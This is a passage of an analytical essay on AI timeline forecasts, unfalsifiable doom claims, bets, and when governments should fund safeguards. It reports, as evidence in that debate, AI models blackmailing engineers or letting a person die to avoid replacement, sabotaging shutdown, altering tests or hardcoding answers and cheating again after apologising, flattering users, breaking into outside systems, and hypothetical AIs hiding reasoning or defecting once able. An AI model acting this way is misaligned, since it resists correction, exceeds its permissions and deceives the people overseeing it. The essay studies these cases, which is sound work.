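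The latest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's systems had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. That would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on a measure where it had been far behind.

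Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the post all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this as AI that a company would rather have than the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI | Lifland's median | Main reason given for the change |
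|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in the tasks AI can complete |
| November 2026 | No median given; the authors range from 35% to 65% before 2028 | Same range | METR's study of Anthropic |

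### When a moving date is a bad sign

In December 2022, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, about four and a half years away. Three years later, in January 2026, it was almost five years away. A critic could cite this part of his record to argue that the date was simply receding. Lifland's median got closer over a similar period, from 39 years away in 2021 to nine years away in January 2026.

A forecaster can be honest even if her predicted date keeps moving steadily later. If she always gives some kind of AI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, her median arrival date will stay about six and a half years away, however long she has waited.

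But her probability for a fixed date has to fall as the date approaches. At the start of 2026 she should give a 65% chance of arrival by the end of 2035. If nothing has arrived, that should drop to 41% by the start of 2031 and 10% by the start of 2035. Someone who still says 65% in the last week of 2035, and in January moves the deadline to 2045, has ignored ten years of evidence. Repeated misses should also make her doubt her estimate of 10% a year. If that estimate were right, four medians in a row would pass without arrival only one time in sixteen.

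A more demanding test is to ask forecasters beforehand which observations would move their date earlier and which would move it later. Someone who knows only those answers and the results should then be able to predict which way the date will move. A forecaster whose date moves later after bad results and earlier after good ones is revising it. If the date changes only when it arrives, and is always postponed, the deadline is receding and the next one deserves little trust.

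The forecasts behind *AI 2027* pass most of this test. The scenario contained numbers that people could check, and its writers checked them in public. They moved their dates later while progress lagged behind the scenario, and earlier when METR measured faster progress. But Lifland said he moved his forecast later in July 2025 partly because of corrections to the team's own earlier model.

Other changes would have been hard for an outsider to predict. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of what an automated coder must be able to do, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because a new system, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He may have been right, but a lower requirement brings the forecast date forward even if measured progress stays the same.

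In August the team also began to state all their forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. AI Futures Project says they had previously been unclear about this, and some of them had already been assuming it. The condition makes the forecasts more informative about technology but harder to refute. If a large laboratory pauses its work for a few months and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, people will argue about whether the pause was long enough to explain the missed forecast.

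November's revision depends heavily on one study that outsiders can't fully check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder to verify. Lifland and colleagues also admit that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI progress would be as fast as they now think it is. Forecasters who are surprised by slow progress one year and fast progress the next are responding to evidence, but a reader should allow for another surprise of the same size.

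Anthropic predicted that what it calls "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, a deadline that is still ahead, but did not say exactly what would count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, tries to restate it in testable terms, and argues that it is unlikely to come true. The post also calls it unfortunate that Anthropic made no intermediate predictions, which would have let people notice early if the forecast was going wrong.

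### Do false alarms discredit the next warning?

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* reviews about a century of predictions that one technology or another would destroy civilisation. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that bombers would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* warned in 1972 that the world would run out of resources and choke on its waste. Fears of fallout gave way to fears of nuclear winter. Civilisation has survived, so the essay looks for a common cause of these fears in how such ideas spread, and treats the fear of AI as the latest example.

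The novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow gave one of the most confident of these warnings. In a lecture to American scientists in December 1960, he said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most if the nuclear powers reached no agreement on tests, the arms race sped up and other countries joined it. He correctly predicted that China would soon have the bomb, which it tested in 1964. But no nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in war during those ten years, and none has since.

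In Snow's defense, his condition wasn't fully met, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1963 that banned all tests except those underground. More seriously, his argument never supported his date. He reasoned that if enough states have enough bombs, some will eventually explode through accident, folly or madness. That could be true whether the average wait is ten years or five hundred. The deadline made his warning more urgent, but when it passed, a reasonable argument lost some of its credibility.

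The sceptic's strongest argument is about how much evidence a warning provides. In the story of the boy who cried wolf, suppose there is a 5% chance of a wolf on any given night. If the boy shouts on 90% of nights with a wolf and 10% of nights without one, hearing a shout should raise our estimate of that chance to 32%. If he shouts on 90% of nights whether or not there is a wolf, our estimate should stay at 5%. Similarly, if alarming ideas about technology spread equally well whether true or false, the number of people alarmed about AI is no evidence of danger.

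But it isn't evidence of safety either. The villagers who stop listening to the boy should go back to the 5% they would have believed without him, not to zero. To find out whether 5% is right, they have to look for wolf tracks. Palladium concedes that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the general pattern.

It also matters who raised the earlier alarms and on what grounds. Simon's failed prediction, which was not a warning, is evidence about the programs of the 1960s but says little about METR's measurements in 2026. A forecaster's own misses are more relevant, particularly if the next forecast uses the same method. Someone who had predicted extinction by AI in 2010, 2015 and 2020 with the same argument each time would deserve less attention in 2026 than someone making a first forecast.

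Some alarms look false only because people acted on them. By Palladium's own account, most rich countries required industry to clean up its waste in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. People who had warned that somebody had to stop pollution were right, although any who said that nothing could stop it were wrong. Anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, but in this case laws, filters and measurements of cleaner air support the claim.

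### A loan against the end of the world

Forecasters who miss a deadline lose some reputation, which they can often recover by explaining what went wrong, whereas bettors lose money. But a bet needs a settlement date, and a pessimist who bet on human extinction and won would also be dead and unable to collect.

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Because a pessimist could not collect after the world ended, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the deadline. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended as long as ordinary human beings are still walking about on the Earth's surface.

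The arrangement is a thirteen-year loan that the borrower need not repay if the world ends. To find the probability at which it is fair, let p be the chance that AI ends the world before the deadline, and let r be the yearly interest rate after inflation. Caplan could have invested his $100 elsewhere and had 100 × (1 + r)^13 dollars by 2030. By lending it to Yudkowsky he can expect 200 × (1 − p). The two are equal when

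p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even chance of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

At a 2% rate, people should prefer Yudkowsky's side if they put the chance of doom above 35%, and Caplan's if they put it lower. But taking the bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky's own probability was above 35%. If the world survives, he will have paid about 5.5% a year above inflation to borrow $100. That is less than many people pay on a credit card, so a borrower with no worries about AI might accept the same terms.

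Other pessimists may refuse to bet only because they can borrow more cheaply from a bank, and a bank loan also goes unpaid if everybody dies. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *AI 2027*, a commenter who offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon considered this objection. The commenter replied that a pessimist should borrow from the bank until further borrowing no longer seems worthwhile, then take the bet as well if it is still attractive.

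If the bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky had no deadline, Caplan would pay $100 today and Yudkowsky would repay him once it was settled that AI will never end the world. That could never be settled, because no number of safe years rules out a later disaster. Yudkowsky would therefore keep the $100 whatever happened, and Caplan would lose his money even if he were right. Nobody could infer either man's beliefs from such terms.

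A larger repayment wouldn't make up for having no deadline, because it would never come due. Even with a deadline a hundred years away and interest at 2%, Yudkowsky's side would have to promise about $1,115 in today's money to keep the break-even chance at 35%, and the sum grows as the deadline moves further off.

Two people who disagree about whether dangerous AI will eventually arrive could bet one year at a time. Each January the sceptic would lend the pessimist $100, and the following January, if the world still existed, the pessimist would repay $103. With interest at 2%, this is fair if the chance of doom that year (the hazard rate) is about 1%. Either could stop or ask for new terms as the evidence changed. In practice, the extra dollar is so small that the risk of the pessimist forgetting to repay would matter more than the risk from AI.

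### A bet that both sides can collect

Bets are simpler when both sides would survive the predicted event. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Each staked $10,000, and the winnings go to a charity of the winner's choice. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. Armstrong and Sotala cite Kurzweil's side of this dispute as an example of a prediction that people can check without rewording it.

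The two men still had to agree on detailed rules. Three judges each talk to the computer and to three humans, for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and do well enough when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

Those rules matter more now than they did in 2002. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that people who had talked for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. That result would pass the Turing test as many people had earlier described it. It doesn't win Kurzweil the bet, because the bet gives judges two hours, which lets them ask much harder questions than they could in five minutes.

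The bet has about three years left, unless a machine passes under the agreed rules before then. If a machine first passes in February 2030, Kapor will have won, even though a computer can pass the test.

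## Testing an undated claim against present AI systems

The passing of time alone can't refute an undated claim. But the claim usually rests on a theory, and that theory may predict things that anyone can check today. If those predictions fail, the claim loses support, though it could still be true.

### How chemists found element 72

Popper's example was the claim that an element with atomic number 72 exists. By 1920 chemists knew elements 71 and 73, and the periodic table had a gap between them. Like any existential claim, this one is unfalsifiable in isolation.

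Niels Bohr's theory of the atom made the search for element 72 more definite by implying that it would behave chemically like zirconium. The Niels Bohr Institute reports that others, including experimenters in England and France, placed it among the rare earths, a group of very similar metals. *Element 72—Hafnium* explains that if Bohr was right, chemists should look in zirconium minerals. George de Hevesy and Dirk Coster therefore obtained zircon from a geological museum. *Hafnium and Niels Bohr* reports that they announced the new element, hafnium, in 1923, based on six lines in its X-ray spectrum.

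Finding nothing new in the zircon would have counted against Bohr's theory but would not have refuted the claim that element 72 exists. If the element had turned up with the chemistry of a rare earth, the claim would have been true and Bohr's prediction wrong.

Popper's account makes Bohr's contribution sound more decisive than it was. According to *Element 72—Hafnium*, Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table in the nineteenth century, had already expected an undiscovered element with an atomic weight of about 180 (the modern value is 178.5) to resemble zirconium. Mendeleev had less reason for his guess, since nobody then knew how many rare earths there were. But the prediction is weaker evidence for Bohr's theory if someone could reach it without that theory.

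### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares think some end points are "easy calls" even when the path and the date are "hard calls". Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two examples from their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket won't win, though nobody knows which numbers will come up. An ice cube will have melted ten minutes after it falls into hot water, though nobody can work out where each molecule will be. Steven Adler, in his review of the book, adds the example of the chess program Stockfish, which you can predict will beat you even though you can't foresee its moves. He describes easy calls as predictions of where a system will settle whichever path it takes.

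The lottery has a draw, the ice melts within minutes and a chess game ends within hours, so a wrong prediction would soon be exposed. People have also watched a great many of each. These examples show that someone can predict a result without knowing the details, but not that someone can predict an unprecedented event without any idea of when it will happen.

Szilard's warning about the atomic bomb is a better example, because the event was unprecedented and he couldn't date it. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but didn't know which element could sustain one. He tried several, and by late 1938 he had almost given up. Then chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and early in 1939 Szilard and others measured the neutrons it released. A chain reaction needs each split atom to release enough neutrons to split at least one more, and uranium seemed to do so. Szilard therefore had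 both a mechanism and a measurement to support the warning he wrote that year.

AI in 2026 resembles nuclear physics in 1939 in that working systems exist and researchers can measure their progress. It is closer to nuclear physics in 1933 in another respect. Adler points out that nuclear scientists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI.

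The book also describes a fairly easy kind of prediction, in a passage that *Book Review* quotes. A forecaster notices that the laws of physics seem to allow something and predicts that "eventually someone will go do it". Aeroplanes and moon rockets fit this general rule, but people remember those examples because someone built them. The United States spent about fifteen years and a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered aircraft before cancelling it in 1961, and no crewed aircraft has flown on nuclear power since. That doesn't refute the rule, because it is one of Watkins's all-and-some statements: for every machine that physics allows, there is a time when someone builds it.

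Yudkowsky and Soares have more specific reasons to expect superintelligence, which Kraus (2025) lists in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*: some companies say they are trying to build it and have strong commercial reasons to succeed, AI may speed up its own development, and nothing in physics requires silicon to remain inferior to brains. Several companies are also trying several methods, so one failure wouldn't stop the rest. Melting ice is predictable for a similar reason, since many different paths lead to the same result. Unlike melting ice, however, AI development can change in response to a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop the research, and if people believed their prediction and stopped it, the prediction would fail.

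People who claim that dangerous AI will eventually arrive, without saying when, have good evidence that the date is hard to predict. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. Herbert Simon's estimates for AI, by contrast, were too early. This record suggests that nobody should trust a precise date, but it doesn't make it any more certain that dangerous AI will eventually arrive.

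Yudkowsky and Soares make their strongest claim about a second end point, which is what happens after someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Adler divides their argument into three parts: the system will have goals its makers didn't intend, those goals will be easier to achieve without people, and the system will be capable enough to kill everyone. An ice cube melts whatever route its molecules take, but the conclusion that everyone will die depends on all three parts being true.

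Kraus mentions that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. This estimate has a deadline, because AI would have to kill Roose before he died of something else. Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive in time, each of the three parts would need a probability of about 99.8%, given the parts before it, to produce that figure. If each had a probability of 90%, the result would be 73%.

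### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) ask what the theory that dangerous AI will eventually arrive predicts about AI systems that already exist. If it predicts nothing about them, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for a date, and they agree that demanding an actual hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. Their objection is better than Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis because they say what kind of test they want. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an obvious interest in the dispute.

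A theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should have consequences for systems that laboratories have already trained. Bohr's theory had testable consequences of this kind, unlike the bare claim that element 72 exists. Barnett and his coauthors think Yudkowsky and Soares have failed this test before. The critics say the two men wrote about AI for years without predicting language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, and then said their views had been compatible with the new evidence all along.

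In a comment on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum post, one reader argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. The reader added that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI could think of it too. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such deception is. That likelihood depends on what training does to real systems.

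Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving children, but it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Similarly, they argue, training an AI to be helpful will produce a system with strange preferences that happen to make it helpful in training. Barnett and his coauthors reply that evolution could change only the genome, which holds little of what a brain learns, whereas training adjusts every number in an AI model directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison, because people raised where everybody condemns lending at interest usually come to condemn it too.

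Another commenter on the forum replied that trainers don't choose those numbers individually. They choose a simple measure of success and a simple rule for changing the numbers, both of which would easily fit in a genome. Neither analogy can settle how much control this gives trainers, but researchers could find out by training models towards known goals and checking which goals the models acquire.

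### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by existing AI systems and claim that these look "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". According to this theory, AIs have odd motives that usually, but not always, lead them to be helpful. Barnett and his coauthors reply that all six are human failings.

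In the best-known case, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's later report on 16 models, in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar acts when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* includes an account from an experimenter who was surprised that prompts written for one Claude model worked unchanged on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek.

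The experiment doesn't measure how often such behaviour would happen outside the test, because the researchers had built a scenario that left the models few other options. According to Willison (2026), a member of Anthropic's alignment team told a journalist that the purpose was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Belshaw, in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4, which found "a lack of coherent misaligned tendencies". But the experiment does show that training had not given these models a firm rule against blackmail.

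The blackmail is less clearly alien. People also blackmail others to keep their jobs, and the models had learned from a vast amount of writing by and about people. The same is true of another test on the list, in which nine out of ten models chose to let a person die rather than accept an update, or at least acted out that choice. Both theories can explain these results, so the results don't favour either one.

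Cheating on coding tasks also fits two theories that lead to the same prediction. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't write a program that passed its tests, it sometimes returned the expected answers directly or changed the tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again somewhere harder to notice. One theory is that training had rewarded passing tests, so the model acquired a drive to pass them. The other is that it behaved like a student who copies the answers.

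This kind of cheating also wasn't new. A commenter on the forum version of the essay cites a 1998 experiment with a simulated cyclist. The researchers rewarded the program for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't claim credit for predicting such failures, but the experiment still supports their premise that a system may learn what its trainers reward instead of what they want.

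An update made ChatGPT praise its users excessively, probably because users had given high ratings to answers they liked. People also flatter each other for approval. OpenAI noticed the problem and corrected it, which is how Barnett and his coauthors expect safety to improve.

Antisemitic posts by Grok, xAI's model, are harder to classify. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and Barnett and his coauthors point out that Hitler was a human being. S.K., who annotated their essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated reportedly caused the posts, and that almost no ordinary person would react to it that way. S.K. seems to be right that an employee wouldn't, although the character Grok adopted came from human writing.

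The last item on the list is chatbots that encourage users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that a chatbot will say this is harmful when asked, but may still do it hours into a conversation. This supports their narrower point that knowing what is right doesn't make an AI do it, but it doesn't establish an alien motive, since people also act against principles they sincerely hold.

The supplement may have better evidence for strange motives elsewhere. In one story, a Claude model playing Minecraft repeatedly walled other players into a small box to "protect" them, which few human players would do by mistake. In another example, GPT-5 wrote bad prose that other language models rated as excellent. The Minecraft story is an anecdote from social media, but researchers could test the prose example by asking people and models to judge the same passages. If the models agreed with each other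 and consistently disagreed with people, that would show a measurable difference in taste.

At present, each side can apply its own label, "alien" or "human-like", to almost anything. A fairer test of the two theories would require defining both terms before looking at the evidence. Judges could then read descriptions of new incidents without knowing which theory they were testing, and say whether a person in the same position might have done the same thing.

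The labels may also matter less than they seem to in this dispute. Another commenter on the forum called alien preferences a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. Someone else replied that dropping this premise replaces Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with a different one. That objection is fair, but the undated claim that dangerous AI will come doesn't depend on their argument alone.

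### How much good behaviour should count

Barnett and his coauthors also point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't cover, yet rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that training has repeatedly rewarded these systems for sounding friendly, so their friendly words are weak evidence of their motives. Barnett and his coauthors compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office. The biscuits could be poisoned, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

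S.K. also argues that there are no plots because no current model could take over the world or survive without people, so an attempt would gain it nothing. This explains why a model with hostile goals might do nothing, but a model without hostile goals would also do nothing. The lack of plots is therefore compatible with hostile goals, but S.K.'s explanation is not evidence that models have them.

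Bad behaviour can be stronger evidence than good behaviour, because it appears despite training. But if bad behaviour raises the probability of a theory, good behaviour must lower it at least slightly. Suppose someone gives the theory of alien drives a 50% chance, and a test would reveal bad behaviour 60% of the time if the theory is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Bad behaviour should then raise her estimate to 75%, and good behaviour should lower it to 33%.

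If the test is much less sensitive, with a 2% chance of misbehaviour if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false, misbehaviour should still raise her estimate from 50% to 67%, while good behaviour should lower it only to 49.7%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat one friendly conversation as almost no evidence. But a hundred independent tests without misbehaviour would lower her estimate to 27%.

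The tests may not be independent. S.K. says that the leading models probably detect when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, a second hundred tests may add almost no evidence to the first hundred. Situations that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work would help more.

### Before and after an AI can overpower people

The book's defenders have a deeper objection to all such tests. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a period before AI can defeat humanity and a period after. They argue that engineers can correct mistakes in the first period, but that their methods must work "on the first try" in the second, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Kraus reports that they compare this to a spacecraft that has to survive near Mars after engineers have tested it only on Earth.

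Adler mentions NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which apparently crashed when it arrived in 1999. But NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1 in 1976, succeeded. Engineers can learn a lot from tests under different conditions if they understand how the conditions differ. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly object that nobody understands AI well enough to learn from tests in this way.

Barnett and his coauthors doubt that there will be a clear division. They give Microsoft as an example of something between a powerless tool and a ruler of the world, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which people can observe problems and correct them. They also argue that OpenAI's models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company repeatedly released them and fixed what went wrong.

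Gradual progress doesn't rule out a sudden change in behaviour. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a debate with fellow AI researcher Richard Ngo about how AI would develop, saying that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth changes. For example, a patient AI might cooperate for as long as rebellion would fail, then stop cooperating when it expected to win. Kraus criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for not making clear why they expect such a clean break in the case of AI.

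An AI that couldn't defeat humanity might still be able to copy itself to another computer, steal money or disable a monitoring program. If it has hostile goals and is waiting for opportunities, it should sometimes take these smaller ones. If models keep passing up chances that they believe are real and would go unnoticed, that would count against the theory that they are hostile and waiting, though an exceptionally patient AI might pass them up too.

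S.K. points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its systems step by step but fails to notice that one has become hostile. The system's reasoning is no longer in a language that researchers can read. The scenario shows how repeated correction could fail, but a fictional failure isn't evidence that it will. It does give a reason to monitor whether researchers can still read the reasoning of the most capable systems.

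Yudkowsky and Soares go further and write that lessons from current models might become useless once AIs modify themselves or researchers find a new method. They may be right, but the more they rely on this, the less their six kinds of misbehaviour can support a prediction about superintelligence, because blackmail by a current chatbot would then be little better as evidence about later systems than friendly behaviour is.

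### What the break-ins of 2026 establish

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) entered outside systems without authorization. These incidents verify the existential claim that some AI agent will at some time break into a system it has no permission to enter, and nothing later agents do can make that claim false.

The stronger claim, that someone will build a superintelligence that escapes human control and kills people on a vast scale, remains open. An agent can break into a company's network without being superintelligent, having any goal beyond completing its task, or being able to resist shutdown, so even a hundred such break-ins wouldn't verify the stronger claim.

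The incidents may still make the stronger claim more probable. How much more probable depends on whether people who reject that claim expected such incidents. Adler quotes Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who is sceptical of catastrophic risk, as agreeing "100 percent" that an AI will at some point escape from a laboratory, spread across the internet like a virus and do significant damage, though Lee doubts that this could lead to extinction. A break-in gives someone who already expected worse, as Lee did, little reason to change his mind, but it should greatly change the view of anyone who thought AI agents would always respect their limits.

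Barnett and his coauthors wrote in 2025 that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task). By that standard, the incidents make unauthorized break-ins a plausible future risk too. This doesn't commit them to predicting extinction, which still has no precedent.

Investigators would need to know why each agent broke in. An agent that did so because it was the quickest way to finish its assignment has the same fault as the cyclist that rode in circles. An agent that broke in to get something unrelated to its assignment, and hid this from its operators, would be much better evidence of unintended drives.

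### Predictions that could settle the dispute

The table gives some predictions that each theory suggests about systems short of superintelligence, though the theory's supporters might want to change them. The middle column assumes that odd drives survive training, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. The last column assumes that developers can correct problems as they appear, as Barnett and his coauthors believe.

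| Test | If odd drives survive training | If ordinary correction works |
|---|---|---|
| Train models towards a known goal, then change their circumstances | They often pursue something else | They mostly keep to the goal |
| Repeat the same secret tests on each new generation | Misbehaviour stays level or rises as ability grows | Misbehaviour falls |
| Repeat a scenario that produced misbehaviour, with clearer instructions | Misbehaviour mostly continues | Misbehaviour mostly stops |
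| Give a model a convincing chance to gain power unnoticed | It behaves worse than when people are watching | It behaves the same |

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, and noted that Steve Omohundro had predicted a drive for self-preservation in 2008. When the AI researcher Neel Nanda investigated, he found that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. Confusion can also be dangerous, but better instructions might fix it, unlike a drive for self-preservation.

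Both sides would have to give numbers and deadlines before seeing the results. Barnett and his coauthors call harmful behaviour "rare", but if people have a billion conversations with AI each day and one in a million goes badly wrong, that is a thousand daily failures. They could say how far the rate should fall by the end of 2028, and what rate would make them doubt that ordinary correction is working. Yudkowsky and Soares could say how much misbehaviour they expect by then, and how capable a system must be before good behaviour would count in its favour. If they say no system short of superintelligence could qualify, the criticism that their theory is functionally unfalsifiable is correct.

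Dangerous AI could still arrive even if the theory of alien drives failed every test in the table. An AI might have human ambitions, or it might obey someone who wanted to kill people. The undated claim would have lost one argument in its favour, just as the claim that element 72 exists would have if Hevesy and Coster had not found it in their zircon.

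## When a date changes what to do

A government can prepare for a dangerous superintelligence without being sure that one will ever arrive, but what it funds this year can depend heavily on when it expects the danger.

### When to start building a defence

Suppose a government is considering a corps of inspectors who could check what AI laboratories are training. The corps needs a lead time of L years for recruitment and training before it is useful. It costs 1 unit a year from the day it starts, where a unit might be a billion dollars. If it is ready when a dangerous superintelligence arrives, it averts 200 units of expected loss.

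If the government starts now, the inspectors will be ready in L years. Waiting until next year would delay them by a year. Starting now costs 1 extra unit and protects one extra year, the one that begins L years from today. Let p be the probability that dangerous AI arrives in that year. The earlier start saves 200p units on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is at least 1/200, or 0.5%.

Two governments could both give a 90% chance that dangerous AI will eventually arrive and still reach opposite decisions. If one spreads the 90% evenly over the next thirty years, p is 3%, and starting now saves 6 units on average at a cost of 1, so it should start now. If the other spreads it evenly over the next thousand years, p is 0.09%, and starting now saves only 0.18 units on average for the same cost, so it should wait.

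A longer lead time could reverse the first government's decision. If inspectors needed forty years to get ready, they would be useless to a government that expects any arrival within thirty, and it should look for something quicker. The second government's decision will eventually change too. As years pass without arrival, its remaining probability is spread over fewer years, and p reaches 0.5% after about 911 years. The government would learn a great deal about AI long before then, which is a reason to repeat the calculation every year.

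Real forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that expert-level AI would arrive during the next US presidential term, or about 9% a year. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 gave probabilities equivalent to 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points a year for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. If the inspectors could help only against that catastrophe, they would have to avert between 1,100 and 1,700 units to be worth starting now.

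They might well do so. Such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people. If the government valued each life at $1 million, the deaths alone would be a loss of $800 trillion. A corps that costs $1 billion a year would then be worth starting even if it could prevent only one such catastrophe in 400.

### Acting without a date

The threshold for p is the yearly cost divided by the loss averted. If the inspectors averted 2,000 units instead of 200, the threshold would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%, and both governments should start at once. A date affects the decision only if plausible forecasts of p fall on both sides of the threshold, so a cheap measure against a great danger may be justified without a date.

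In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommend measures of this kind. They want the US government to take "low-regret policy actions", meaning ones that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They discuss an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of US AI companies asked the government to support tools for slowing the automation of AI research. Building the tools should cost much less than slowing the research, so a smaller chance of needing them soon is enough to justify building them.

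A government that took only cheap measures might feel that it had dealt with the problem, even if some expensive ones were also worth their cost. The notes to a 2026 podcast interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, list a related common mistake, which is choosing the plan with the least regret instead of the one with the most impact.

Developers can use an observed capability instead of a date to decide when to act. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind plans to avoid severe harm from AGI. They are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive, though they find 2030 plausible. To prevent misuse, they test what each model can do and set a score at which it could become dangerous, for example by helping someone attack critical infrastructure. A model that reaches the score needs tighter security and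 restrictions on who can use it. If no model reaches it until 2060, most of the spending on these protections can wait until shortly before then.

Shah and colleagues also want their approach to be "anytime", meaning the company could put its safeguards in place quickly whenever it had to. They therefore focus on methods that fit the way companies already train models. They recognise that other methods might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but those might not be ready in time.

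A safeguard that is installed in response to a trigger still takes time to install. Suppose an AI system becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks of a certain length, and the length it can manage doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in the spring of 2026. A trigger at a quarter of the dangerous length would give eight months' notice, so a safeguard that takes a year to install would need a trigger at an eighth. If AI then sped up its own development and the doubling time fell to two months, the trigger at an eighth would give only six months' notice.

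Shah and colleagues take that possibility seriously and say it could leave very little time to notice problems and react. They assume instead that capability won't make large jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If it did jump, a system could pass the trigger and the danger point together, without warning. They also leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work, so their plan doesn't fully cover the event that most undated warnings are about.

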